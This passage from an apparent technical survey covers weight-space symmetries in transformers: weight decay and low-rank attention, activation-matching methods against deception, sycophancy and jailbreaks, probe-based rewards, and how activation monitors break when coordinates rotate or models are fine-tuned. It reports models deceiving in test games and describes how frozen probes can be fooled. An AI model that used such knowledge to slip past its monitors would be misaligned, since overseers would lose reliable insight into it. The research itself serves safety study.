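Without a penalty, SAEs trained from different random starts settled on different combinations. In GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 most important features in one run had a close match in another. An L1 penalty raised this to 94.9% but barely changed the average number of active features (64.00 to 63.47) or the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction. This consistency between runs matters to anyone who wants to interpret the features. However, the penalty did not simply select the one aligned direction, since 73% of the top features were still only partly aligned with it.

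### Weight decay on two matrices that multiply

In standard attention, the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O each have the form W = FGᵀ. For any invertible matrix M of matching size, replacing F with FM and G with G(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves W the same but can change ‖F‖² + ‖G‖², the sum of the squared entries of F and G. A squared-norm penalty reduces this sum.

To find its orbit minimum, write W in its singular value decomposition, W = USVᵀ. The sum of the singular values s₁, s₂, … on the diagonal of S is the nuclear norm of W, and

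Σ sᵢ = tr(UᵀFGᵀV) ≤ ‖UᵀF‖·‖VᵀG‖ ≤ ‖F‖·‖G‖ ≤ ½(‖F‖² + ‖G‖²).

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have unit length, so multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ cannot increase a norm. The third follows from (‖F‖ − ‖G‖)² ≥ 0. All three become equalities when F = U√S and G = V√S, so the orbit minimum of the squared norms is

2·Σ sᵢ,

twice the nuclear norm of the product. For example, let F have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and let G be the identity. The squared norms add up to 84. The balanced version has 3 and 1 on both diagonals and a total of 20, which is 2 × (9 + 1).

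The difference matters because a penalty on the sum of singular values eliminates weak directions, while a penalty on the sum of their squares only shrinks them. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, work this out for a two-layer linear network with standardized inputs. Splitting the map into two penalized matrices subtracts λ from each singular value and removes those below λ. Penalizing a single matrix divides each of them by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.5, the results are:

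| Strength in the data | Product of two matrices | Single matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |

The product has rank 3 and the single matrix has rank 5. A developer who penalizes the size of attention weights is therefore penalizing the rank of the attention map, perhaps without knowing it.

Kobayashi and colleagues prove that this holds for any differentiable task loss that depends only on the product. The local minima of the two penalized losses correspond exactly if the nuclear-norm version has the same rank limit. The gap between the two losses also closes exponentially during training with infinitely small steps, as long as the weights stay bounded. It closes because of the same cancellation as for one neuron, with FᵀF − GᵀG in place of w² − a². So the pressure towards low rank begins long before training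 converges.

### Does it happen in language models?

AdamW shrinks the weights separately from the gradient, so the theorem does not cover it exactly, and Kobayashi and colleagues tested AdamW by experiment. They measured a pseudo-rank, the share of singular values needed to reach 95% of their total. This metric is sound because the singular values of the product don't depend on M. In language models with 125 million parameters, stronger decay on the attention weights lowered the pseudo-rank of both products. Even the usual strength of 0.1 reduced it noticeably. Vision transformers showed the same pattern.

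The effect on performance was small. An attention decay of 0.1 gave the best perplexity at every level of MLP weight decay. With the strongest MLP decay, for example, perplexity was 11.63 with no attention decay, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25.

In the published weights of Llama 2 7B, the average of the squared norms of each head's paired matrices almost equaled the nuclear norm of their product. The matrices' norms are therefore close to the smallest that give the same product, as the theory predicts. This doesn't show that the product has low rank, since a full-rank product can also come from matrices with the smallest possible norms.

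A larger study found a weaker effect at normal settings. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained versions of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, the query-key and value-output products were both nearly full rank, and so were the attention matrices of the fully trained public model. A decay of 1.0 cut the pseudo-rank of the query-key product roughly in half but left the value-output product close to full rank.

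The theory does not explain why the query-key product is the more sensitive one. It applies most directly to values and outputs. OLMo-2 uses rotary position encoding, so its loss depends on more than the product W_QW_Kᵀ, and it also normalizes queries and keys, which lets their matrices shrink without changing the function. In a model with rotary encoding but no such normalization, only each coordinate pair's scale is free to change the norms. The orbit minimum is then

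2·Σₚ ‖Qₚ‖·‖Kₚ‖,

where Qₚ and Kₚ are the two columns of the query and key matrices that belong to pair p. This favors switching off whole pairs, which also lowers the rank, but it is not the nuclear norm.

Han and colleagues also found that models trained with stronger decay learned more from later fine-tuning, sometimes even when their loss before fine-tuning was worse. They conjecture that lower-rank attention contributes to this. But stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made sentiment and topic easier to read from the activations with a linear probe, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of rank.

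A constraint can also make a penalty on the weights pointless. Guerrero forces the columns of each query and key matrix to be perpendicular and of unit length. Each matrix's squared norm then equals its number of columns, so weight decay has no effect on it. Constraining both matrices also limits how large the attention scores can be, so the constraint is more than a choice of coordinates.

### Matching activations to make a model more honest

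Some alignment methods train a model to have similar activations on two prompts, in the hope that it will behave similarly on both. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana et al., 2024) pairs prompts about the model itself with prompts about someone else. One prompt says "you" want to steal an object and asks which room you would suggest to yourself. Its partner replaces "you" with a burglar named Bob. Fine-tuning reduces the mean squared difference between one attention layer's outputs on the two prompts. The idea comes from empathy research linking altruism to overlap between how the brain represents oneself and others.

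Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, pair a plain prompt with a "wrapped" version that contains a misleading cue, such as the user's preference for a wrong answer. Their activation consistency training minimizes

‖h(wrapped prompt) − h₀(plain prompt)‖²,

averaged over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. Here h is the residual stream of the model in training, and h₀ is the stream of the model before training, which stays frozen.

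The frozen target strongly affects the orbit minimum. Suppose the two activations are (1, 3) and (3, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6, and a common factor c rescales the trained model's activations.

| c | Both activations rescaled | Target frozen at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 2.88 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 8.9 |
| Close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 10 |

When both activations come from the model in training, shrinking them reduces the squared distance between them to almost nothing, although their cosine stays at 0.6. If one activation is a frozen target, rescaling the other reduces the distance only a little before increasing it again. The lowest squared distance that rescaling can reach is the target's squared length times 1 − cos², which is zero only if the directions match.

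This test gives a different result for each method when applied to the published losses. These results are inferences from the formulas, not findings of the two papers.

| | Self-other overlap | Activation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Target | moves with the model | frozen |
| Control of scale | none in the loss | from the frozen target |
| Trainable weights in the language models | additions to the query and value matrices | attention weights |
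| Effect of shrinking all the compared activations | loss can approach zero | loss stays above zero unless directions match |

In the language models, neither method can freely rescale the whole residual stream, because the embeddings and MLP weights are frozen. But self-other overlap can still reduce its loss by shrinking the value vectors in the chosen layer. This weakens the layer and so changes the function the model computes, and the loss used for the language models has no term for general ability to oppose this.

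Carauleanu and colleagues also trained a small agent with Leaky ReLU neurons, in a game where it could lure another agent into a trap. Every weight was trainable, and they added a term that keeps the agent's movements close to those of the original. They describe this term as a guard against over-optimizing the overlap. It limits changes in behavior, but it is constant along the orbit, so it cannot stop the hidden activations from shrinking while the next layer's weights grow. The overlap term's minimum along the orbit is zero for every policy. The agent's behavior still moved close to that of an agent trained without any reward for deception, so training did more than rescale the weights.

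The language models' behavioral results are strong on the main test. In that test, the model and Bob both want an expensive object, and pointing Bob to the room with the cheap one counts as deception. The last column shows results for a different story, a treasure hunt, in which all three models were deceptive nearly every time before training.

| Model | Deceptive before | With a request to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
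|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 0% |

The models were still at least 95% accurate at identifying where Bob believed an object was, so they had not lost the distinction between themselves and Bob. Scores on a general test of conversation changed little for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the other two.

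The internal measurement is a poor guide to these results. In Mistral, the average squared difference in the MLP layers fell from 0.107 to 0.078, but deception in the treasure hunt did not fall. In Gemma, the MLP figure stayed at 0.527 while deception almost disappeared. Carauleanu and colleagues then looked at Gemma's attention layers, where the difference fell from 11 to 7.67. Shortening the attention outputs by 16%, without changing their direction, would produce the same drop. Shrinkage is less likely to explain the MLP results in the other models, because the MLP weights were frozen and a normalization layer sets the size of the MLP inputs. Dividing the difference by the activations' average squared length would distinguish shrinkage from greater similarity.

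Irpan and colleagues first tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the plain prompts. The model then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting one layer gave only 65%. Identical activations can therefore produce most of the desired behavior, though training the model to match them reached only 64%.

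A simpler method, output training, trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the same answer it gives the plain prompt. It did about as well as activation matching against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, but better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average jailbreak success rate was 38.1% after activation matching and 5.7% after output training. Activation matching did less harm to ordinary use, with the model answering 88.3% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 75.5% after output training.

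As output training made Gemma 3 4B less sycophantic, the distance between its activations on plain and wrapped prompts rose. Activation matching reduced that distance but barely improved the output-training loss. A model's answers can therefore become more consistent while its activations become less alike by this measure, so the distance can't reliably replace a behavioral test.

Using both methods together gave about the same result as output training alone. Irpan and colleagues suggest that the activation loss's weight of 0.0001 was too small to matter when the two were combined. The right weight depends on the scale of the residual stream. If a model computed the same function with residual stream activations ten times as large, the activation loss would be 100 times as large at the same weight.

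Both of Irpan and colleagues' methods assume that the model already behaves well on the plain prompt, so the researchers kept only examples where it did. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites a finding by Africa and Mani that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse. A frozen target holds the scale of the activations fixed, but it also preserves any flaws in the original model's response.

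## Rewards computed from activations

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. If the score is computed from the model's own activations, it depends on the weights as well as the output. Standard reinforcement learning for language models leaves out the gradient of the score with respect to the weights, so it doesn't directly train the model to improve the score by changing coordinates. When developers differentiate a penalty, training uses the corresponding gradient and can reduce the penalty this way.

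### Two terms, one of them dropped

Let p(y) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the output y, and let R(y, θ) be the reward. The expected reward is J = Σ p(y)R(y, θ), summed over all outputs. Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule gives two sums. Since ∇p = p·∇log p, they become

∇J = E[R(y, θ)·∇log p(y)] + E[∇R(y, θ)].

*Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives this formula for any average in which the parameters affect both the probabilities and the quantity being averaged. The first part, the score-function term, needs only the reward's value for each sampled output, so it works even when the reward has no useful derivative. The second part differentiates the reward while holding the output fixed.

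Policy-gradient methods, the usual choice for language models, keep only the score-function term. The gradient is still correct when the reward is, say, whether a program passes its tests, because the test result doesn't depend on θ once the program is written. A reward computed from activations still depends on θ after the output is fixed, so dropping the second term changes what training optimizes.

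### Why the score-function term ignores coordinates

Let v be a direction along the orbit. Output probabilities don't change there, so

∇log p(y)·v = 0

for every output y. Multiplying by the reward, whatever its value, still gives zero. Because this holds for each sampled output and not just on average, it also holds when developers subtract a baseline, normalize the rewards or clip large updates. These steps only change the number that multiplies ∇log p(y). The argument also covers accidental degeneracies, as long as the change leaves the probabilities of the sampled outputs the same.

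Suppose a one-neuron model chooses between answers A and B. Its activation is w, and it picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wa)). When w = 2 and a = 0.5, this probability is 73%. The reward is minus the activation, so it is −2 for either answer.

| Vector | Value in (w, a) | Dot product with the orbit direction (2, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| ∇log p(A) | (0.13, 0.54) | 0 |
| ∇log p(B) | (−0.37, −1.46) | 0 |
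| ∇R | (−1, 0) | −2 |

Both answers earn the same reward, so their contributions to the score-function term cancel on average, and the reward has no effect. Differentiating the reward would instead shrink w.

In a language model, the activations also depend on the output, because the model reads each token it has written. Suppose the reward is the negative of a neuron's activation, which is 2 after answer A and 5 after answer B. The rewards are then −2 and −5, so training makes A more likely. Training doesn't directly favor a network that still answers B but with an activation of 0.5.

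The choice of coordinates still affects the strength of the preference. If the same network had activations ten times as large, the gap between the two rewards would be 30 instead of 3. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes this factor of ten, but only if the activation is the whole reward. If the reward also includes a point for a correct answer, for example, the scale of the activations determines how much that point counts.

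### What still moves a network along its orbit

The proof covers the gradient, but Adam's steps can also have a component along the orbit. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but had rotated queries and keys. The copies kept computing the same function, apart from rounding error, under both plain gradient descent and a version of Adam with one common scale for all weights. Under ordinary Adam, they differed after the first step by about 10,000 times as much as copies whose weights started with random differences of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

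Singh found the same early split in LoRA adapters, small added matrices that developers often use for fine-tuning. Adam is also sensitive to rotations of the whole residual stream, and *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) treats the resulting differences between training runs as noise. So the coordinates at the start of reinforcement learning can affect which function Adam finds, even though the gradient has no component along the orbit.

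Plain gradient descent also drifts, because its steps are straight and the orbit is curved. For a single neuron whose loss or reward depends only on wa, every step adds some multiple k of (a, w) to the weights (w, a). The imbalance then becomes

(w + ka)² − (a + kw)² = (1 − k²)(w² − a²).

With k = 0.01, each step removes 0.01% of the remaining imbalance, so 37% is left after 10,000 steps. Noise from sampling different outputs changes the size and sign of k, but k² is never negative, so the noise adds to this drift instead of averaging out.

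The drift is faster when steps are so large that the weights oscillate, which happens when the loss's curvature reaches 2/η for learning rate η. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, study this regime in a two-weight model, in matrix factorization and in a two-layer ReLU network. In the two-weight model, which fits a target value t with the product wa, the oscillations reduce the imbalance. Training can settle only where

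|w² − a²| ≤ 2√(1/η² − t²).

For wa = 6 and η = 0.1, the limit on the imbalance is 16. The setting (0.2, 30) has an imbalance of about 900, so it can't be a stable endpoint, even though it computes the same function as (2, 3).

Weight decay moves weights along the orbit too, by shrinking their norm. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) combined weight decay, momentum, noise and finite steps in one set of equations. For one image classifier, the equations describe how 12,751 combinations of weights change during training.

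These effects can raise or lower an internal metric, but a policy-gradient update doesn't reinforce the drift that happens to increase the reward. Many developers add a KL penalty to keep a model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model. This penalty can't keep the internal coordinates from changing, because it depends only on outputs. A probe can give very different scores on a model and its reference even when the KL divergence between them is zero.

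### Methods that compare weight settings

A policy-gradient update compares different outputs from one set of weights and drops part of J. A method that compares different sets of weights responds to all of J, so it can directly favor coordinates that score better.

Evolution strategies work this way. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned language models of up to 8 billion parameters by adding random noise to all the weights, scoring about 30 noisy copies, and moving the weights towards the noise that scored best. On an arithmetic puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 60.5% accuracy, versus 32.5% for the best policy-gradient run. These rewards depended only on the model's answers. If the reward were instead minus the activation, a copy with w = 1.9 would score higher than one with w = 2.1 even if both gave the same answers, so training would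 lower w.

Choosing among checkpoints by an internal metric has a similar effect. Suppose random drift changes the scale of a network's activations by about 10% per run without changing its outputs. Out of 20 runs, the one with the smallest activations will typically be about 17% below the average. A developer who repeats this ten times, always continuing from the run with the smallest activations, would reduce them to about 15% of their original size, even if every run used policy gradients.

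### Does reinforcement learning find it anyway?

Critics of probe-based rewards argue that moving a probe from the loss to the reward only slows training down. They say reinforcement learning is meant for problems without a useful gradient and can solve them, so a model will eventually find whatever earns a high score, including activations that the probe misreads.

Supporters reply with the symmetry argument. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the matrices around it can change a frozen probe's score without changing the probability of any output. Policy-gradient training reinforces outputs, so it can't reinforce the rotation.

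The reply is correct about coordinates, but it doesn't rule out high-scoring outputs that are bad in ways the probe misses. Experiments have found that models trained with a probe in the reward can learn to produce such outputs. Even rare outputs come up in a large training run. The hallucination study described below used roughly 12 million scored samples, so an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would have appeared over 1,000 times.

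*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a 2026 review of this research, calls the two kinds of pressure direct and indirect. It credits Taufeeque and colleagues with the proof that policy gradients apply no direct pressure, and notes that the proof doesn't cover every reinforcement learning algorithm. Activations can also change as a side effect when the outputs change, as happens in ordinary reinforcement learning without a probe.

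### Scoring with a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, removed the policy's own coordinates from the reward. (The policy is the model in training.) They wanted to reduce false claims in long factual answers by Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter Google model. Checking such claims usually takes a stronger model with web search, which is too expensive to do throughout training. They therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro check about 5 million claims once, and grade Gemma's attempts to fix the false ones. Then they trained four probes on Gemma's activations:

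| Probe | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Localization | Which tokens belong to the same checkable claim |
| Classification | Whether the claim is false |
| Correction | Whether a proposed correction fixes the claim |
| Retraction | Whether a proposed retraction withdraws the right claim |

When the classification probe's score reaches 0.7, the system prompts the model to maintain, retract or correct the claim. The correction or retraction probe then supplies the reward, provided that the original Gemma, as judge, rates the text readable and specific. Retractions receive at most 0.65 because they are easier than corrections. Before training, only 15% of Gemma's attempted corrections worked, compared with 69% of its retractions.

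The researchers compute the reward by passing the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and applying the probes there. The reward therefore depends only on the text, so ∇R is exactly zero. Drift from Adam or weight decay can't change a given text's score, and neither can choosing among checkpoints.

Prasad and colleagues say that gradients can't flow through the probes because the probes run on the frozen copy. But a standard policy gradient wouldn't differentiate through the probes even if they read the policy itself, so the copy mainly protects against drift. They also conclude that the policy's behavior was much easier to change than its representations. The experiment can't test this, because changing the policy's representations without changing its text earned no reward.

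The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The remaining 13 came from resolving the flagged claims. The original model, with the same probes and with corrections inserted in the same way, reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%. Training and choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections therefore accounted for a little under half of the total reduction.

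The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't improve by saying less. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks changed little, and the largest drop was 2 points. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its consistent mistakes could count as successes, although the researchers also checked examples by hand. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 if Gemini had done the grading.

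After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the policy's own activations as on the frozen copy's. When the probes chose the best of 32 candidates, the rates of successful corrections and retractions were nearly the same with either set of activations. This is unsurprising, because the training settings allowed only small changes to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam moves a weight by at most about 0.00036 in 360 steps, or 2% of a weight of 0.02. Weight decay shrank the weights by less than 0.0004% in total. A longer run with a higher learning rate would be a harder test.

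A drawback of the frozen copy is that its activations don't reflect how the policy arrived at its text. Two policies that write the same answer for different reasons therefore get the same reward.

### A better reward without better behavior

A reward computed from activations can fail even when no weights change. The 2026 study *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* used sparse autoencoder features from Octo, a model that controls a robot arm, as a reward in simulated tasks. In a small pilot, the features had been associated with success. Octo generated several short sequences of actions, and the robot carried out the one with the highest reward. These sequences had much higher rewards than randomly chosen ones, but the robot didn't succeed more often.

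| Method | Successes in four episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo as normally run | 4 |
| The researchers' own sampler, without reranking | 3 |
| Highest reward from the chosen features | 1 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 |
| Random choice | 1 |

Four episodes are too few to measure success rates. Random choice did just as badly, so the reranking procedure may have caused the drop, and the features didn't help. But no function-preserving change could have raised the reward here, because the network stayed the same.

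Selecting outputs by an internal score worked better for Prasad and colleagues. When they used probes to choose among 256 candidates from the original Gemma, they got successful corrections and retractions nearly 15 percentage points more often than when Gemma rated the candidates in words. One likely reason is that they had trained the probes on hundreds of thousands of graded attempts, whereas the only evidence linking the robot features to success came from a small pilot.

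### Training signal or held-out test

Some safety researchers call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They want to keep these tools as a held-out test that training has never optimized against. If a developer trains only on behavior, an auditor can still look at the model's written reasoning and activations. If the developer also trains on the activations and the bad behavior disappears, the auditor can't easily tell whether the model has improved or the measurement has stopped working.

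Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defends this research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. He argues that all training optimizes some imperfect stand-in for good behavior, and that only experiments can show which stand-ins are safe to use. Internals might help specify goals that are hard to judge from outputs, such as good behavior that doesn't depend on the model detecting that it is being watched. (Scoring with a frozen copy gives up much of this advantage.) He also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the main test, and points out that when one tool fails, others may still work.

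In the discussion of Nanda's essay, critics said that AI companies tend to assume a useful technique is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that other researchers could easily run the experiments to show harm, and that doing so should be a priority. Another participant noted that a conventional reward model with a linear output is already much like a probe on the last layer, and that using it hasn't obviously damaged interpretability.

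*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* proposes, as a compromise, that developers may train on internals if they validate with other measures that don't tend to fail together with the ones used in training. For example, they can hold out probes trained on different data or at different layers, or train new probes afterwards. Symmetry limits how independent frozen probes can be, because one rotation of the residual stream can disrupt the probes at every layer. New probes trained after the rotation would not have this problem.

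Nanda worries more about regularly retraining a probe during training than about keeping it frozen, because the model might end up with representations that no probe can read. The symmetry argument supports him when the developer backpropagates through the penalty. A rotation of the representations can lower a frozen probe's score, but a new probe can then recover the information. If the developer keeps refitting the probe, a rotation no longer lowers the score, so the penalty pushes the model to remove the information itself. Policy gradients don't directly push the model towards either change, and the review cites experiments in which periodic retraining made little difference to how honest the trained models were.

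## Monitors when the coordinates move

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activations it reads. If a developer updates the network but not the probe, those weights may no longer match the coordinates. The developer can't detect the mismatch from the outputs, because the network may behave exactly as before.

### Frozen and refitted probes

A probe with weights w and offset b gives the activation h a score of wᵀh + b and flags it if the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a function-preserving change turns every h into Dh, where D is an invertible matrix. The frozen probe now returns

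wᵀDh + b,

which is generally a different number. A probe with the weights D⁻ᵀw, where D⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of D, returns the old score for every input, because

(D⁻ᵀw)ᵀDh = wᵀD⁻¹Dh = wᵀh.

For example, let w = (1, 0), b = 0 and the threshold be 3. A harmful request has the activation (4, 1) and a harmless one has (1, 0).

| Change | Harmful | Harmless | Frozen scores | Corrected weights | Corrected scores |
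|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | (1, 0) | 4 and 1 | (1, 0) | 4 and 1 |
| Rotation by 37° | (2.6, 3.2) | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.6 and 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | 4 and 1 |
| Quarter turn | (−1, 4) | (0, 1) | −1 and 0 | (0, 1) | 4 and 1 |
| Scale × 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 0) | 2 and 0.5 | (2, 0) | 4 and 1 |
| Scale × 4 | (16, 4) | (4, 0) | 16 and 4 | (0.25, 0) | 4 and 1 |

After the 37° rotation, the frozen probe still ranks the harmful request higher but no longer flags it. The quarter turn reverses the ranking. Halving the scale makes the probe miss the harmful request, and quadrupling it makes the probe flag the harmless one. A positive scale factor never changes the ranking, so a new threshold repairs the probe in both scaling cases. In a transformer with RMSNorm, both rotations and a common scale factor can leave the outputs unchanged.

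Refitting a linear probe loses nothing in principle, because D⁻ᵀw is also a linear probe that training could find. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that few families of probes have this property. If a family stays the same when any invertible matrix or constant shift is applied to the coordinates, and a finite list of weights describes each probe in it, then the family consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree 1 case. Single-neuron probes don't qualify, because a rotation spreads the neuron over many coordinates.

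In practice, the result of refitting a probe depends somewhat on the coordinates, because developers usually penalize large probe weights. Suppose a probe has one weight w and one training example, with activation h and a target score of 1, and training minimizes (1 − wh)² + w². The best weight gives the example a score of h²/(h² + 1), so rescaling the activation from 1 to 10 raises the score from 0.5 to 0.99, and rescaling it from 1 to 0.1 lowers the score to 0.01.

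Many developers first standardize the activations by dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The result no longer depends on each coordinate's scale, but it now depends on rotation. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, standardizing gives both a standard deviation of 1. If the activations are rotated by 45° before standardizing, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 7.1, so both are divided by the same number. The activations then still vary ten times as much along one direction as along the other, and the penalty favors the direction with more variation.

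### Moving a sparse autoencoder between models

A rotation can also disrupt an SAE's encoder, which reads activations through fixed weights. McCann (2026) tested this in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* on nine copies of the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70m, each trained from a different random start. He measured explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

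An SAE trained on one model did badly on the others. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, depending on the layer, and was negative from the third layer on, so predicting the average would have been better. McCann then rotated the other model's activations before giving them to the SAE. To find the rotation, put the centered activations of the two models on the same text into matrices A and B, with one row per token, and minimize

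‖BR − A‖²

over all rotations and reflections R. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Since R doesn't change the size of B, minimizing the distance means maximizing the trace of RᵀBᵀA. If BᵀA has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, the answer is R = UVᵀ.

Using one such matrix for each pair of models at each layer raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99. In a 104,448-parameter toy transformer that checks nested brackets, the explained variance was within 0.025 of what the SAE achieved on its own model.

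Each fitted rotation R looked random. The squared distance between R and the identity matrix is 2d − 2·tr(R). A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so for d = 512 the distance should be about √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99. The angles by which R turns the space also matched those of random rotations, and R was no closer to a reordering of coordinates than a random matrix.

McCann's other main finding is hard to reconcile with this. He trained a separate SAE on each model and matched their decoder directions. At intermediate layers, the best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. Such close matches should not occur if the models' coordinates differ by random rotations, because the best match for a given direction among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.16. McCann explains the matches by saying that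 the decoders agree while the encoders read from rotated coordinates. This explanation seems incomplete, because rotating a model's activations also rotates the directions needed to rebuild them.

The high cosines may come from a shared starting point, if the SAEs began with the same random decoder directions and stayed close to them. With eight times as many directions as dimensions, an SAE can rebuild activations in many ways, so training may not have to move its directions far. Training the SAEs from different random starts would test this.

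Two of McCann's results also suggest that good reconstruction is weak evidence about individual features. In the toy model, the SAE reconstructed random noise almost as well as it reconstructed the activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, when the noise had the same mean and covariance. In Pythia, after the rotation, the same SAE feature's activations on two models had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44. A monitor based on one feature may therefore still fail on the second model.

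The study has a single author, and its largest model is small by current standards. Separately trained models also don't compute exactly the same function, so some of the mismatch may come from differences in what they learned.

### Ordinary training and fine-tuning

Coordinates also drift within a single training run. McCann trained an SAE on a Pythia model at step 3,000 and applied it to the same model at step 143,000. Explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, and a fitted rotation raised it to 0.73. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the performance of probes on models that were still training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map plus a constant shift, fitted without labels, restored it in all nine cases.

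Most monitors run on finished models, which developers then fine-tune or compress. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for four properties, including harmful requests and private data, then updated two language models (2 and 7 billion parameters) in twelve ways. Duan measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

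| Update | Median change in AUC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% |
| LoRA adapter merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% |
| LoRA adapter on a quantized model (QLoRA) | −0.057 | 53.8% |

The probes in Duan's test probably survived quantization because the tools used there leave the residual stream unrotated. Duan suggests instead that quantization is mild because its designers aim to preserve the model's function, but a rotation like QuaRot's also preserves the function and can still break a probe.

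Most of the damage from fine-tuning was drift. Across 42 cases, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also ran the same unlabeled prompts through the old and new models, fitted a matrix that maps the new activations back to the old ones, and kept the frozen probe. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although to count as repaired, a probe only had to regain half the lost AUC or reach an AUC above 0.70.

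Frozen probes performed well in a study of larger changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied them unchanged to the chat version of each model and to a version trained on another model's written reasoning. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, a set of prompts in which safe requests contain alarming words.

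Geometry explains part of this. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation. At 30° it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to 0.90. The probes on the reasoning models kept even more, 88% to 98%, perhaps because part of the turn was in directions that the probe doesn't read. The two classes were also easier to separate in the updated models, which hid some of the loss. The frozen probes had AUCs 0.006 to 0.033 lower than new probes trained on the updated models.

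The property being monitored may explain much of the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. Duan's XSTest probes were the most robust of the four kinds, with large drops in 8% of cases, compared with 57% for private data. But in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), XSTest probes lost 8 to 10 percentage points of AUC when a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on refusals. Probes that read an activation's similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts lost less than 5 points on average. A rotation of the activations doesn't change these cosine similarities if the reference prompts are rerun through the updated model.

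SAEs also often keep working after a model is fine-tuned, according to two studies that Tsatsos summarizes. Kissane and colleagues (2024) replaced activations in a Mistral-7B chat model with an SAE's reconstructions. An SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85% of the chat model's performance, and one trained on the chat model preserved 99.01%. The same transfer worked poorly for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that reconstructions were only 7% to 8% worse across three model families, but the features were active in different patterns.

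### A stable ranking with an unstable threshold

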